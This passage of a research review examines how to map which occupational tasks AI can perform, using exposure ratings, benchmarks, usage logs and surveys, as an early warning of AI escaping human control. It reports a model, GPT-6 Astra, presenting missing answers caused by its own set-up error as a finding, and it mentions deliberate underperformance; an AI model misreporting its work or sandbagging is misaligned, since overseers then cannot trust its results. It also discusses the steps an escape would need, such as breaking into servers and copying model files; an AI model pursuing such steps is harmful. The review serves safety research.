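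The index is most useful for mapping missing abilities where it differs from the older scores. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on the 2023 rubric because they don't write much, but high on suitability for training because instruments quickly show whether their actions worked. Musicians and chief executives score high on the 2023 rubric but low on suitability for training. A researcher who relied on the 2023 scores alone might miss control-room tasks that AI could learn fairly soon. However, a high suitability score doesn't mean that anyone has trained a system on these tasks. The zeros for physical work are there because the study left out robots.

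### Whether the scores measure AI at all

Models' ratings could agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that two of the most-cited scores largely relabel an old distinction between thinking and manual work. The two are the GPT-4 score from Eloundou's team and the AI Occupational Exposure index, which economists built from people's judgements of how AI applications relate to human abilities.

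| Correlation across 773 occupations | Eloundou's GPT-4 score | AI Occupational Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| With cognitive ability | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| With manual ability | −0.83 | −0.91 |

The correlations with cognitive ability don't by themselves show that the scores are flawed, because language models may really be better at desk work than at manual work, in which case any valid score should correlate with cognitive ability. But Rai also found that both scores' association with higher wages reversed once the analysis accounted for cognitive content. This suggests that studies using the scores may be attributing to AI something that was already true of office jobs. A third score, which compares the text of AI patents with task descriptions, has almost no correlation with the other two. Rai argues that it doesn't have the same fault, but doesn't claim that it is right.

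The reinforcement learning study suggests something similar. Across all tasks, its occupation scores correlate at 0.91 with Eloundou's GPT-4 scores and at 0.85 with the human ones. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink dropped the tasks that need a body, the correlations fell to 0.38 and −0.10. Some divergence is natural because the two scores measure different things, but much of the agreement over the whole economy evidently came from the easy observation that chatbots can't do physical work.

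This matters for warning of loss of control because many of the relevant tasks are cognitive, and a score that separates programmers from bricklayers does not help much to identify which parts of a programmer's work AI still can't do.

### How much credit to give software nobody has built

Even if all raters agreed on the labels, they would still need to decide how much E2 and E3 should count. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) examined this choice. Seven freely downloadable models rated 18,796 tasks under a rubric updated for a 2026 system that can browse the web, fill in forms, and work with email and spreadsheets. In the version shown below, each model also received news and research passages about AI and information about working conditions. It had to split each task into two to five parts and base the label on the parts that take most of the worker's time.

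The researchers then varied the score for E2 and E3 from 0 to 1 and counted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

| Score for E2 and E3 | Workers, 2023 ratings | Workers, 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

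At the usual score of 0.5, the two sets of ratings give similar totals. At a score of 0, the 2026 ratings give two and a half times as many exposed workers, and at 1 they give a third fewer. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in E2 or E3, whereas the newer models put only 12% to 24% there, and six of the seven used E1 more often than GPT-4 did. Whether exposure appears to have risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on the chosen score, which no experiment can determine. Without the supplied information and the instructions to split up the task, the same seven models' ratings would have given a total of 69.0 million workers instead of 39.0 million.

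Mouchel and colleagues treat the credit for unbuilt software as a choice that depends on the index's purpose. An economist studying this year's labour market has reason to set it low, because many firms will not build the software soon. Someone looking for early signs of dangerous capability should set it higher, because an AI agent that programs well may be able to write the missing software itself.

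### Experts had trouble with the descriptions too

Human experts with fuller task descriptions might give better ratings. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, describes two such trials. In July 2022, 12 computer scientists rated 13 tasks from practical and written tests that certify workers in six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. They rated their confidence that AI could carry out the whole task, from 0% to 100%. This is a stricter question than whether AI could save a worker time, and closer to what a map of missing abilities needs.

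By the OECD's standard, the experts reached a consensus on nine tasks, judging four feasible for AI and five not yet feasible. They disagreed on the other four. The standard required only seven of the twelve experts to agree, so several might not share the consensus view. Their general optimism also varied, with one expert's confidence averaging 30% across all 13 tasks and another's averaging 73%.

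Many of the difficulties came from the task descriptions. One task was to make a three-dimensional computer model of a part, but the description didn't specify the part, and some experts searched the internet to find out what the work involved. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings. For example, the experts were 35% confident that AI could do a briefly described manicure, but only 19% confident that it could do a chemical hair wave with detailed instructions. The OECD acknowledges that the manicure may be easier, so the difference doesn't prove that the short description misled the experts. But a short description can easily leave out the hard part of a task, and O*NET's task statements are often a single line.

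The OECD tried again in September with videos, revised job analyses and separate ratings for the capabilities each task required. The experts welcomed the idea, but the added detail about the work didn't help them enough because they found the capability categories unclear and the rating scale confusing.

The British index in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) combines model ratings of tasks with workers' own reports of what they do, so two people in the same occupation can have different scores. This corrects for task lists that don't match a worker's actual job, but the ratings of what AI can do with each task are still guesses.

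### Checking an old forecast

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* points out that nobody can yet check the predictions of current exposure scores against evidence. Older forecasts are easier to check. The most famous is by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. Experts labeled the occupations they felt sure about, and Frey and Osborne used a statistical model to estimate the rest. They put about 47% of US jobs at high risk, meaning a probability above 70%. They expected three things to hold automation back: perceiving and handling objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

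*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared this forecast with actual changes in employment between 2019 and 2024.

| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations compared | Average change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% |
| Low | 16 | +8% |

The low-risk group did best, as Frey and Osborne's forecast would suggest, but the moderate group lost more than the high-risk group. Individual occupations varied widely around these averages. The high-risk group had both the largest fall (51%, for telemarketers) and the largest rise (131%, for fashion models). Without fashion models, its average would drop from −3% to about −6%, the same as the moderate group's. The sample is also small and unusual, because it includes only occupations near the top or bottom of a separate score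 based on use of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot.

Employment is a poor test of what machines can do. The period includes the pandemic, and demand for a service can change for reasons unrelated to technology. Employment of roofers' helpers fell by 42%, but machines are unlikely to have learned to do their work. Broady and colleagues say their figures don't prove that automation or AI caused the changes.

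The forecast's low ratings are more useful for mapping AI's limits. Frey and Osborne gave writers and authors a 3.8% chance of computerisation. A decade later, human raters in the study by Eloundou's team put the same occupation's exposure at 82.5%. These numbers measure different things, and employment of writers had risen by 4% by 2024. But Frey and Osborne had considered creative intelligence one of the main obstacles to computerisation, and language models could produce fluent prose within ten years. The OECD's ratings became dated even faster. ChatGPT appeared about two months after the second trial, and experts in the project said it had closed some of the gaps they had identified.

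### What ratings are good for

Ratings work best as a first sort of thousands of tasks. They are especially useful for separating tasks that need a body from those that don't, because different models' ratings mostly agree on this and the two groups need different kinds of testing. For the remaining tasks, a researcher can collect ratings from several models and test early the tasks whose ratings differ. Differing ratings often mean that a task statement is vague or combines several activities, and somebody will need to rewrite it before a test can give a clear result.

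Ratings can't establish that AI is unable to do a task. E0 is the label that looks most like "AI cannot do this", but a task may receive it because AI cuts the time the task takes by 40% instead of 50%, because AI's work is slightly worse than a person's, or because the task falls under the rule about human interaction. None of these limitations would necessarily stop a system that is trying to escape human control. For example, an email that is a little clumsier than a professional's could still persuade someone.

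Usage records show how often E0 is misleading. Mouchel and colleagues looked at 1,288 tasks for which people had measurably used Anthropic's AI, Claude. Their 2026 ratings labelled 159 of these (12%) as unexposed, and a version of the index adjusted to fit usage data labelled 24% as unexposed. Most of the tasks labelled unexposed include some writing or paperwork, but their slowest part is something else. The label may therefore be right about the time saved while hiding something AI does well. Use doesn't prove that AI completed the tasks, but it shows that an E0 rating doesn't mean AI has nothing to contribute.

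Ratings also depend on what the rater knows about AI. The seven models in the 2026 study are much smaller than the leading systems they were judging, and the researchers say this may have made their ratings too cautious. A larger model would not remove the problem, because no model learns in training about systems released later. If raters underestimate AI on a step that an escaping system would need, researchers may count on a barrier that no longer exists. They should therefore have a current AI system attempt a task, with suitable tools and more than one try, before they treat it as a barrier.

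## Tests of AI agents on occupational tasks

The most direct way to check a rating is to give an AI system the task and see what it does. Researchers usually do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the results. But the people who design benchmarks choose items for their own purposes and have not covered most of the tasks on O*NET's list, so existing benchmarks can't show whether AI passes or fails each one.

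### How much of O*NET the benchmarks cover

Benchmark coverage is the share of listed tasks that at least one AI test examines. Researchers measure it by matching benchmark items to O*NET's entries, using a language model for most of the matching because there are so many items. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) did this for 43 benchmarks of AI agents in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, which is separate from the TaskNet project.

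The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 items, from which the researchers sampled 10,288. They gave GPT-5 each item's instructions and a list of O*NET's categories, and asked it to name every branch that applied to the item. A branch runs from a job family to an occupation to a task, for example from business and financial operations to accountants to preparing adjusting journal entries. GPT-5 also tagged each item with its work activities. It found a valid job-family branch for 91% of items. In a check of 90 items, its tags agreed with those of two human annotators about 90% of the time.

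A tag means that a benchmark item relates to a task, but the item may test only part of it. For example, an item that asks an agent to fill in an insurance form could be tagged with a medical assistant's "general office duties", even if no benchmark has tested whether an agent can answer the clinic's telephone.

Most of the benchmark items concern computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of US workers. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but only 1.4% of the items involve management and 0.3% involve legal work. They attribute this imbalance to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify and their results are easy to check. The benchmarks also contain very little interaction with other people, such as the persuasion that an escaping AI system might need.

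Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* measures which O*NET tasks benchmarks cover. Mercor started with 29 benchmarks and had a language model tag their items with O*NET tasks. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five items carried its tag. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Six of the 22 job families have no covered tasks. Mercor combined these results with a language model's estimates of how long workers spend on each task, and concluded that about 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

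Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, reported much higher coverage. They divided digital work into 55 subfields and found that 16 earlier benchmarks together touched all but 13. Most of the disagreement comes from the size of the unit used to measure coverage.

| Unit | Covered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Subfields of digital work | 42 of 55 (76%) | Sun and colleagues |
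| Job families | 57%, which matches 13 of 23 | Wang and colleagues |
| Occupations | 208 of 923 (23%) | Mercor |
| Tasks | 924 of 18,797 (5%) | Mercor |

A job family counts as covered if just one item addresses one of its hundreds of tasks, so the 5% figure is the relevant one for a map of individual tasks.

The 5% figure is probably too low, though, and Mercor calls its results provisional. The figure counts only the 29 benchmarks Mercor selected. Mercor capped the number of benchmarks per job family, which lowers coverage of software engineering in particular. It also left out saturated benchmarks, on which the leading models already do so well that scores no longer distinguish them. Some tasks may therefore look untested because AI is good at them.

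Mercor also stands to gain if the AI developers it serves decide they need tests for the other 90% of working hours, and it made some of the 29 benchmarks itself. But the uneven coverage is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. The benchmarks test lawyers' tasks heavily but hardly test those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to build a general benchmark on O*NET's occupational classification, because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few fields. They test models in eleven of these fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and deliberately omit government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. This selection suits tracking revenue and happens to include several fields that matter for safety, but it leaves out mundane tasks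 that may be necessary for loss of control, such as renting a building.

### What workers thought of AI's answers

Tagging shows only what existing benchmarks contain. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech instead wrote new test items for O*NET's tasks. They first used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then turned each task into workplace scenarios of about 150 words, which had to include all the necessary information and require only a written answer.

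The researchers gave each scenario to five models from a set of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 1 to 3 means the answer isn't useful, and 4 to 6 means it needs editing. A 7 means it is just good enough to use as it stands, an 8 means it matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates.

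The first version of the study, from April 2026, had about 17,000 ratings of more than 3,000 tasks. The July version has 60,845 ratings of 6,648 tasks, which is 35% of O*NET's list. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

This is by far the widest test of O*NET's tasks, and the 7-or-higher standard is close to what a map of missing abilities needs, because it measures whether the work is usable without human help. Installation, maintenance and repair has the highest success rate of any job family, at 69%, and legal work has the lowest, at 50%, but AI is not better at repairing boilers than at drafting contracts. The scenarios include only the parts of a mechanic's job that can be done in writing, such as explaining a fault to a customer, and these may well be easier than a lawyer's written work. A map that marked the mechanic's tasks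 as automated on this evidence would be badly wrong.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues mainly asked whether AI's abilities arrive suddenly or gradually. They use "crashing wave" to describe AI going from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time, and "rising tide" to describe it getting somewhat better at almost everything at once. The distinction matters for warning because people may not have the time to react to a crashing wave that they would have with a rising tide.

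To tell the two apart, the researchers looked at how success depends on the time a person needs for the task. If *p* is the chance that an answer is usable without edits, and *T* is the human time in minutes, their fitted curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ *T*

For a ten-minute task, the right-hand side is 0.75 and *p* is 68%. For a task of 100 minutes *p* is 62%, and for one of 1,000 minutes (nearly 17 hours) it is 55%. Because the curve is so flat, when a better model shifts it upwards, success rises by a similar amount on short and long tasks, which is the tide. If the curve were steep, most tasks would be either nearly certain successes or nearly certain failures, and the same shift would turn only a narrow band of tasks from failures into successes.

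Kwa and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation METR, had found that success rates fell much more steeply with task length on research and software tasks. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from the METR data as −1.08, compared with the MIT slope of −0.27. A tenfold increase in task length would lower a 60% success rate to 53% on the MIT slope and 34% on METR's. A hundredfold increase would lower it to 47% and 15%, respectively.

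Mertens and colleagues tried several explanations for the difference. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, but the slope is still −0.99 without the shortest ones. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole gap. The researchers think it more likely that the tasks themselves differ. Most of METR's tasks have a right answer, such as a particular bug to find, and one wrong step can ruin the result, whereas a letter to a client can still be usable if a sentence is clumsy.

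If that is correct, neither curve describes all work, and the steeper one better describes many of the steps in an escape. Breaking into a server or copying a model's files to another computer is more like METR's tasks than writing a letter, because a small mistake can make the whole attempt fail.

Leading models are improving quickly, even if gradually, on the study's tasks. Their success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the trend continues, leading models will produce usable answers to most of the study's tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The April version of the study projected 80% to 95% by 2029. Mertens and colleagues treat these projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

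The study also reports that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This sounds much more dramatic than the other figures partly because the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, so a small upward shift moves the point where it crosses 60% a long way to the right. The researchers prefer to measure progress by success rates.

### Tests that require finished work

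The MIT scenarios limited answers to 700 words and didn't let the models open files or use programs. Other researchers have tested whether AI can deliver the kind of product people are paid to make.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 mainly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, with 30 tasks for each occupation. The tasks call for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar products, and take an expert about seven hours on average. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled products, one by the model and one by a human professional. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals by February 2026.

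The Remote Labor Index also compares AI's work with a professional's, but its projects come from paid freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) found that the best agent tested matched or bettered the freelancer's work on only 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

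An increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months looks more like a wave than a tide. Both findings could still be right, because a freelance project has many parts and the client needs them all. For example, if a project has ten parts that succeed or fail independently, and the chance of getting each part right is 69%, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.69¹⁰, or 2.4%. If the chance for each part rises to 91.5%, the chance for the whole project rises to 41%. Steady progress on the parts would then look like a sudden jump in the share of projects completed. Researchers who tested only whole plans for escaping human control might similarly see almost no progress until shortly before AI could carry one out.

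Agents' Last Exam contains longer and more specialised work. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had completed, many of which had taken them days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer that has the input files and the professional software, and must save its product in an output folder. A program compares the product with a reference that the agent cannot see. The benchmark has 1,490 items, including 323 that have not yet had a final quality check. The designers keep most of the items private so that developers can't train models on the answers.

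Automatic grading excludes some kinds of work. Sun and colleagues reject a task such as designing a role-playing game with monsters, because the result cannot be checked objectively, but accept reproducing an existing game. The tasks therefore involve more reproduction than invention, and leave out the many jobs in which people have to decide what a good result would be.

The strongest system in the paper was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's tool for running AI agents. The trade news site PYMNTS, in *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), reported from an earlier version of the paper that this system completed 26.2% of the items. It completed fewer than 10% of those in the hardest tier, where the average for all systems was below 1%. The newest results are on *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's funders. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads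 with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each. These scores cover 122 public items, so the rise from 26.2% reflects both better models and a different set of tasks.

Epoch AI has tried the most direct test, giving AI work that Epoch's own staff do. In the first attempt, in February 2026, a researcher chose three tasks from his job, and AI failed all of them. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the site's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes him about two hours and which he calls mostly boring grunt work. One agent could not manage the copying and pasting, and another copied the main text but invented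 the footnotes.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a larger version called the Epoch Automation Reports, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research. The graders use a checklist of the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the checklist items. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of these products if an employee had submitted it.

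One of the larger errors came in a pilot experiment, where Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A reader who didn't check the set-up could have drawn a false conclusion, so the 35% of the checklist that Astra missed may matter out of proportion to its share.

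A cheaper approach is to have a language model write the tests. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) combined O*NET tasks with descriptions of software tools and had the model Kimi K2.5 write almost 5,000 workplace scenarios, each with an answer key of the required tool calls. The same model then attempted the scenarios. It made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps, but it scored high on every measure in few scenarios. Kimi also simulated the tools and, in some versions, the user, so a wrong assumption about how offices work could have affected the scenarios, the attempts and the simulated responses at once. The scenarios cover 130 tasks in nine occupations, less than 1% of the tasks in O*NET.

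### Why the scores differ so much

One could fairly claim from these results that AI matches professionals or that it still can't do any of Epoch's tasks properly, depending on which test one cites.

| Test | What the AI works from | Standard for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | A scenario with all the information | A worker would use it unedited | Above 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (2025 models) |
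| GDPval | A task from a digital occupation | An expert's blind comparison | Parity (GPT-5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | A real freelance project | At least as good as the freelancer's | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Files and professional software | A program accepts the whole product | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Staff work, with context to gather | Every item on the checklist | 65% of items met, no product accepted |

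The grading standard alone can greatly change a score. In the MIT study, 60% of answers were usable, but 27% were better than an average worker's. Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, but its average score with partial credit was 77.4%. Partial credit helps show progress early, but only the full-completion rate shows how many tasks AI automated.

Task length seems to explain less about success rates than one might expect, at least for writing. Mertens and colleagues' curve gives a success rate of about 60% for a task of two and three-quarter hours, the median length in their study, and 53% for a task of forty hours. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects at about the time the newest models in Mertens and colleagues' study came out. Something other than length must have made those projects so much harder.

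Missing context is a likely cause. The MIT scenarios supplied everything the model needed, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting this information in a real workplace may be difficult or expensive. Epoch's tasks require the AI to find out for itself what the organisation wants. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, it produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's style, whereas Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one. Somerstep and colleagues tested whether an agent would ask for missing information by removing important details from about 3,200 scenarios. The agent usually asked for only some of them, but often finished the job anyway by inferring the rest.

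A benchmark score also depends on which model is tested and on the "harness", the software that gives the model its tools and keeps it working. On the v1.1 leaderboard of Agents' Last Exam, scores range from 5.7% to 45.9%. On another benchmark that Snorkel AI lists, which involves building financial models in spreadsheets, OpenAI's Astra completed 15.8% of the tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Testing it only in ChatGPT would have understated what it could do.

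A safety map can use a lower quality standard than an employer would, because adequate work may be enough for an AI system to escape. But the test should require the system to find its own information, because an escaping system would not have a 150-word summary of everything it needed to know.

### Passed, failed or untested

A map of what AI can do needs to mark each task as passed, failed or untested. A task counts as passed if some AI system has completed it to a stated standard without human help, and as failed if systems have made a serious attempt and fallen short. Every other task counts as untested, even if the result seems obvious.

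Whether an agent passes a task depends heavily on the success rate required. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing that rate in advance and reporting the most complex level of task at which an agent reaches it. In the MIT study, leading models reached a 60% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half in 2024. With a threshold of 80%, the predicted task length never exceeded about five minutes at any point in the study period. An employer might reasonably insist on 95%. But if a task allows three attempts, a system that succeeds 40% of the time will succeed at least once in 78% of cases, provided the attempts are independent and a failed one does no harm. The map should therefore record the success rate, not just a pass or fail, and whether the task allows a second try.

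A record of a failure should include the date, the system, the tools and the number of attempts. A judgement in October 2025 that freelance projects were beyond AI would have been seriously out of date a year later. The tasks that AI failed in Epoch's February trial should also be retried with current models. Even a recent failure may be due to a poor harness or a model that deliberately underperformed.

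Readers are most likely to misread the untested tasks, because an empty cell on a coloured map looks like something AI cannot do. Suppose that AI had passed half of the 924 tasks that Mercor counts as covered. AI could then complete at least 462 of O*NET's 18,797 tasks, or 2.5%. The share could be as high as 97.5%, because the other 17,873 tasks were not tested. The true share is surely far below that, because so many tasks need a body, but that conclusion comes from evidence outside the tests.

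Many of the empty cells certainly contain tasks that AI does quite well. Mertens and colleagues collected ratings for 6,648 tasks, so at least 5,700 of them lie outside the 924 on Mercor's map, and models gave usable written answers to most of their scenarios. Benchmarks can also drop tasks because AI has mastered them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its own work. The map's maintainers should keep a task's earlier passes on record after a benchmark drops it, and leave a cell empty only if nobody has run the test.

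## Records of which tasks people give to AI

People may already use AI at work for many of the tasks that no benchmark covers. AI companies' records of customer requests could therefore fill some of the gaps left by benchmarks, without anyone having to think of the tasks in advance. However, these records aren't labeled with O*NET tasks, and each company's records cover only the people who chose its product.

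### How a conversation becomes an O*NET task

The best-known example is the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude into O*NET tasks. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from one week in February, drawn from the Claude.ai website and its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

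Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, explain that the classifying software converts each conversation and each task statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then assigns the conversation to the task with the most similar numbers. Anthropic also sorts the conversations into five types:

- **Directive:** The user hands over the whole task, such as translating a document.
- **Feedback loop:** The user hands over the task and then asks for changes, such as a more casual tone in an email.
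- **Task iteration:** The user and Claude work on the task together.
- **Validation:** The user asks Claude for feedback on the user's own work.
- **Learning:** The user wants to understand something.

Anthropic calls the first two types "automation" and the other three "augmentation". These labels describe how the user worked with Claude and don't show whether Claude completed the task to the required standard. In a feedback loop, a person still checks the work.

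### What the index shows

Anthropic's January 2026 edition counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, or about 16% of O*NET's list. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. Across all the samples, about 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks appear. Use is also concentrated in a few tasks. In February, the ten most common made up 19% of conversations on Claude.ai and 33% of API traffic.

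The shortage of new tasks could mean that people have already tried Claude on most of the work it can help with, or that the software keeps matching new kinds of requests to the same few thousand statements.

People use Claude.ai about equally to hand over tasks and to work on them jointly. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) puts the share of joint work, or augmentation, at 52%, down from 57% a year earlier, and Anthropic found a slight increase in February. API use is mostly automated, which is unsurprising because programs send the requests.

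The latest edition, from June 2026, suggests that the division depends heavily on the product. Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary chats and sessions in Cowork, its agent for office work, with sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. The gap was still 0.26 points when both groups used the same model, Sonnet. A high augmentation share is therefore weak evidence that AI needs human help with a task, because people may be using a product designed for conversation.

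The detailed index data that Anthropic published for May 2026 show a problem with the matching, since two of the four occupations with the most use are unexpected.

| Occupation | Share of use | Tasks with data | A task with recorded use (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document management specialists | 5.1% | 8 of 23 | Search electronic sources for information |
| Librarians | 4.2% | 7 of 30 | Locate unusual or unique information |
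| Counter and rental clerks | 2.7% | 4 of 16 | Provide advice on a wide variety of products |
| Editors | 2.6% | 10 of 21 | Edit copy to improve readability |

The heavy use of Claude recorded for rental clerks probably comes from shoppers asking what to buy rather than from clerks, because the task statement closest to the shoppers' questions belongs to rental clerks. The data also give 0% automation and 0% augmentation for every task without recorded use, such as checking library books in and out, so these zeros only mean "no data".

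### A survey that includes people who don't use AI

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they start from workers whose occupations are known. In a national survey published by Equitable Growth, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt University and Harvard University asked workers which of their occupation's ten main O*NET activities they do. They also asked those who use generative AI at work which ones it regularly helps with. An activity's adoption rate is the number of workers who regularly get AI help with it divided by the number who do it. The survey ran in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, by which time 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

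The economists call this use "widespread but shallow". More than 40% of activities have adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% have rates above 50%. The highest rate, 61.3%, is for reading documents to gather technical information.

The shallowness matters for gradual over-reliance because a skill has not disappeared if half the people who do the task still do it without AI. Chat logs can't show how many people do so because they contain no information about non-users. The survey, however, covers only ten activities per worker, misses AI that workers don't notice in their software, and records whether AI helps with an activity, not whether AI completes it.

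### Why chat logs make work look generic

The same economists compared their survey with task data from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, using O*NET's intermediate activities. The Claude data were an early release, from March 2025.

| Source | Largest activity's share of use | Ten largest activities | Correlation with survey | Rank correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.1% | 53.0% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
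| Claude | 16.7% | 46.0% | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Copilot | 23.2% | 60.8% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Survey | 4.1% | 22.2% | | |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the classification. An O*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in a particular occupation, but the classification software usually has no information about the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks AI to analyse data for a study, the right entry is "Research topics in area of expertise". The software may instead assign "Analyze data to identify trends", which isn't listed for economics professors. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this activity. Most people edit as part of another task, such as drafting a contract.

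The rank correlations show that the sources agree more about the order of activities than about how common each one is. A few catch-all activities account for most of the disagreement, and one makes up 50% to 64% of the total squared difference from the survey, depending on the platform. Chat logs may therefore be a fair guide to which broad activities people use AI for, but they are much less reliable for telling a lawyer's editing from a novelist's, which is the kind of detail that makes O*NET attractive for a map.

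Even perfect classification would not turn a share of chats into an adoption rate. The economists write the number of chats about task *t* as

*C*ₜ = *ω*ₜ × *a*ₜ × *n*ₜ

where *ω*ₜ is the task's share of all work, *a*ₜ is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and *n*ₜ is the number of chats needed each time. Suppose two tasks are equally common, and 20% of workers use AI for the first and 40% for the second. If the first takes six chats and the second takes one, the first will produce three times as many chats (0.2 × 6 = 1.2, against 0.4) despite having half the adoption rate.

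Agents make tasks even harder to count. Claude Code splits a piece of programming work into many small API calls, and the index labels each call as a separate task. A large number of records may therefore reflect how the software works more than how many pieces of work people have handed over.

### What happens when only the platform changes

A platform's users also differ from the workforce. Yin and Ogut report that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones, but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation occupations account for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations.

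To find out how much this matters, Yin and Ogut rebuilt an Anthropic measure that combines the exposure ratings from Eloundou's team with records of use. They made ten versions, using logs from different releases of Claude's consumer and business data and from Copilot. They used each version to estimate how employment changed in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared, keeping the ratings, the method and the 13.1 million census survey records the same.

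The estimated relationship between exposure and employment changed by a factor of 1.9 when only the logs were changed. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points in the earliest consumer data from Claude and 0.22 points in the latest. Switching from Claude's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that had both. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the logs to match the occupations of the US workforce, the estimate shrank by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce.

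Collecting more conversations from the same users would make the estimates more precise without removing the bias. Reweighting helps, but it can't correct for differences within an occupation. For example, the few cooks who use Claude probably bring it different tasks from the ones most cooks spend their time on.

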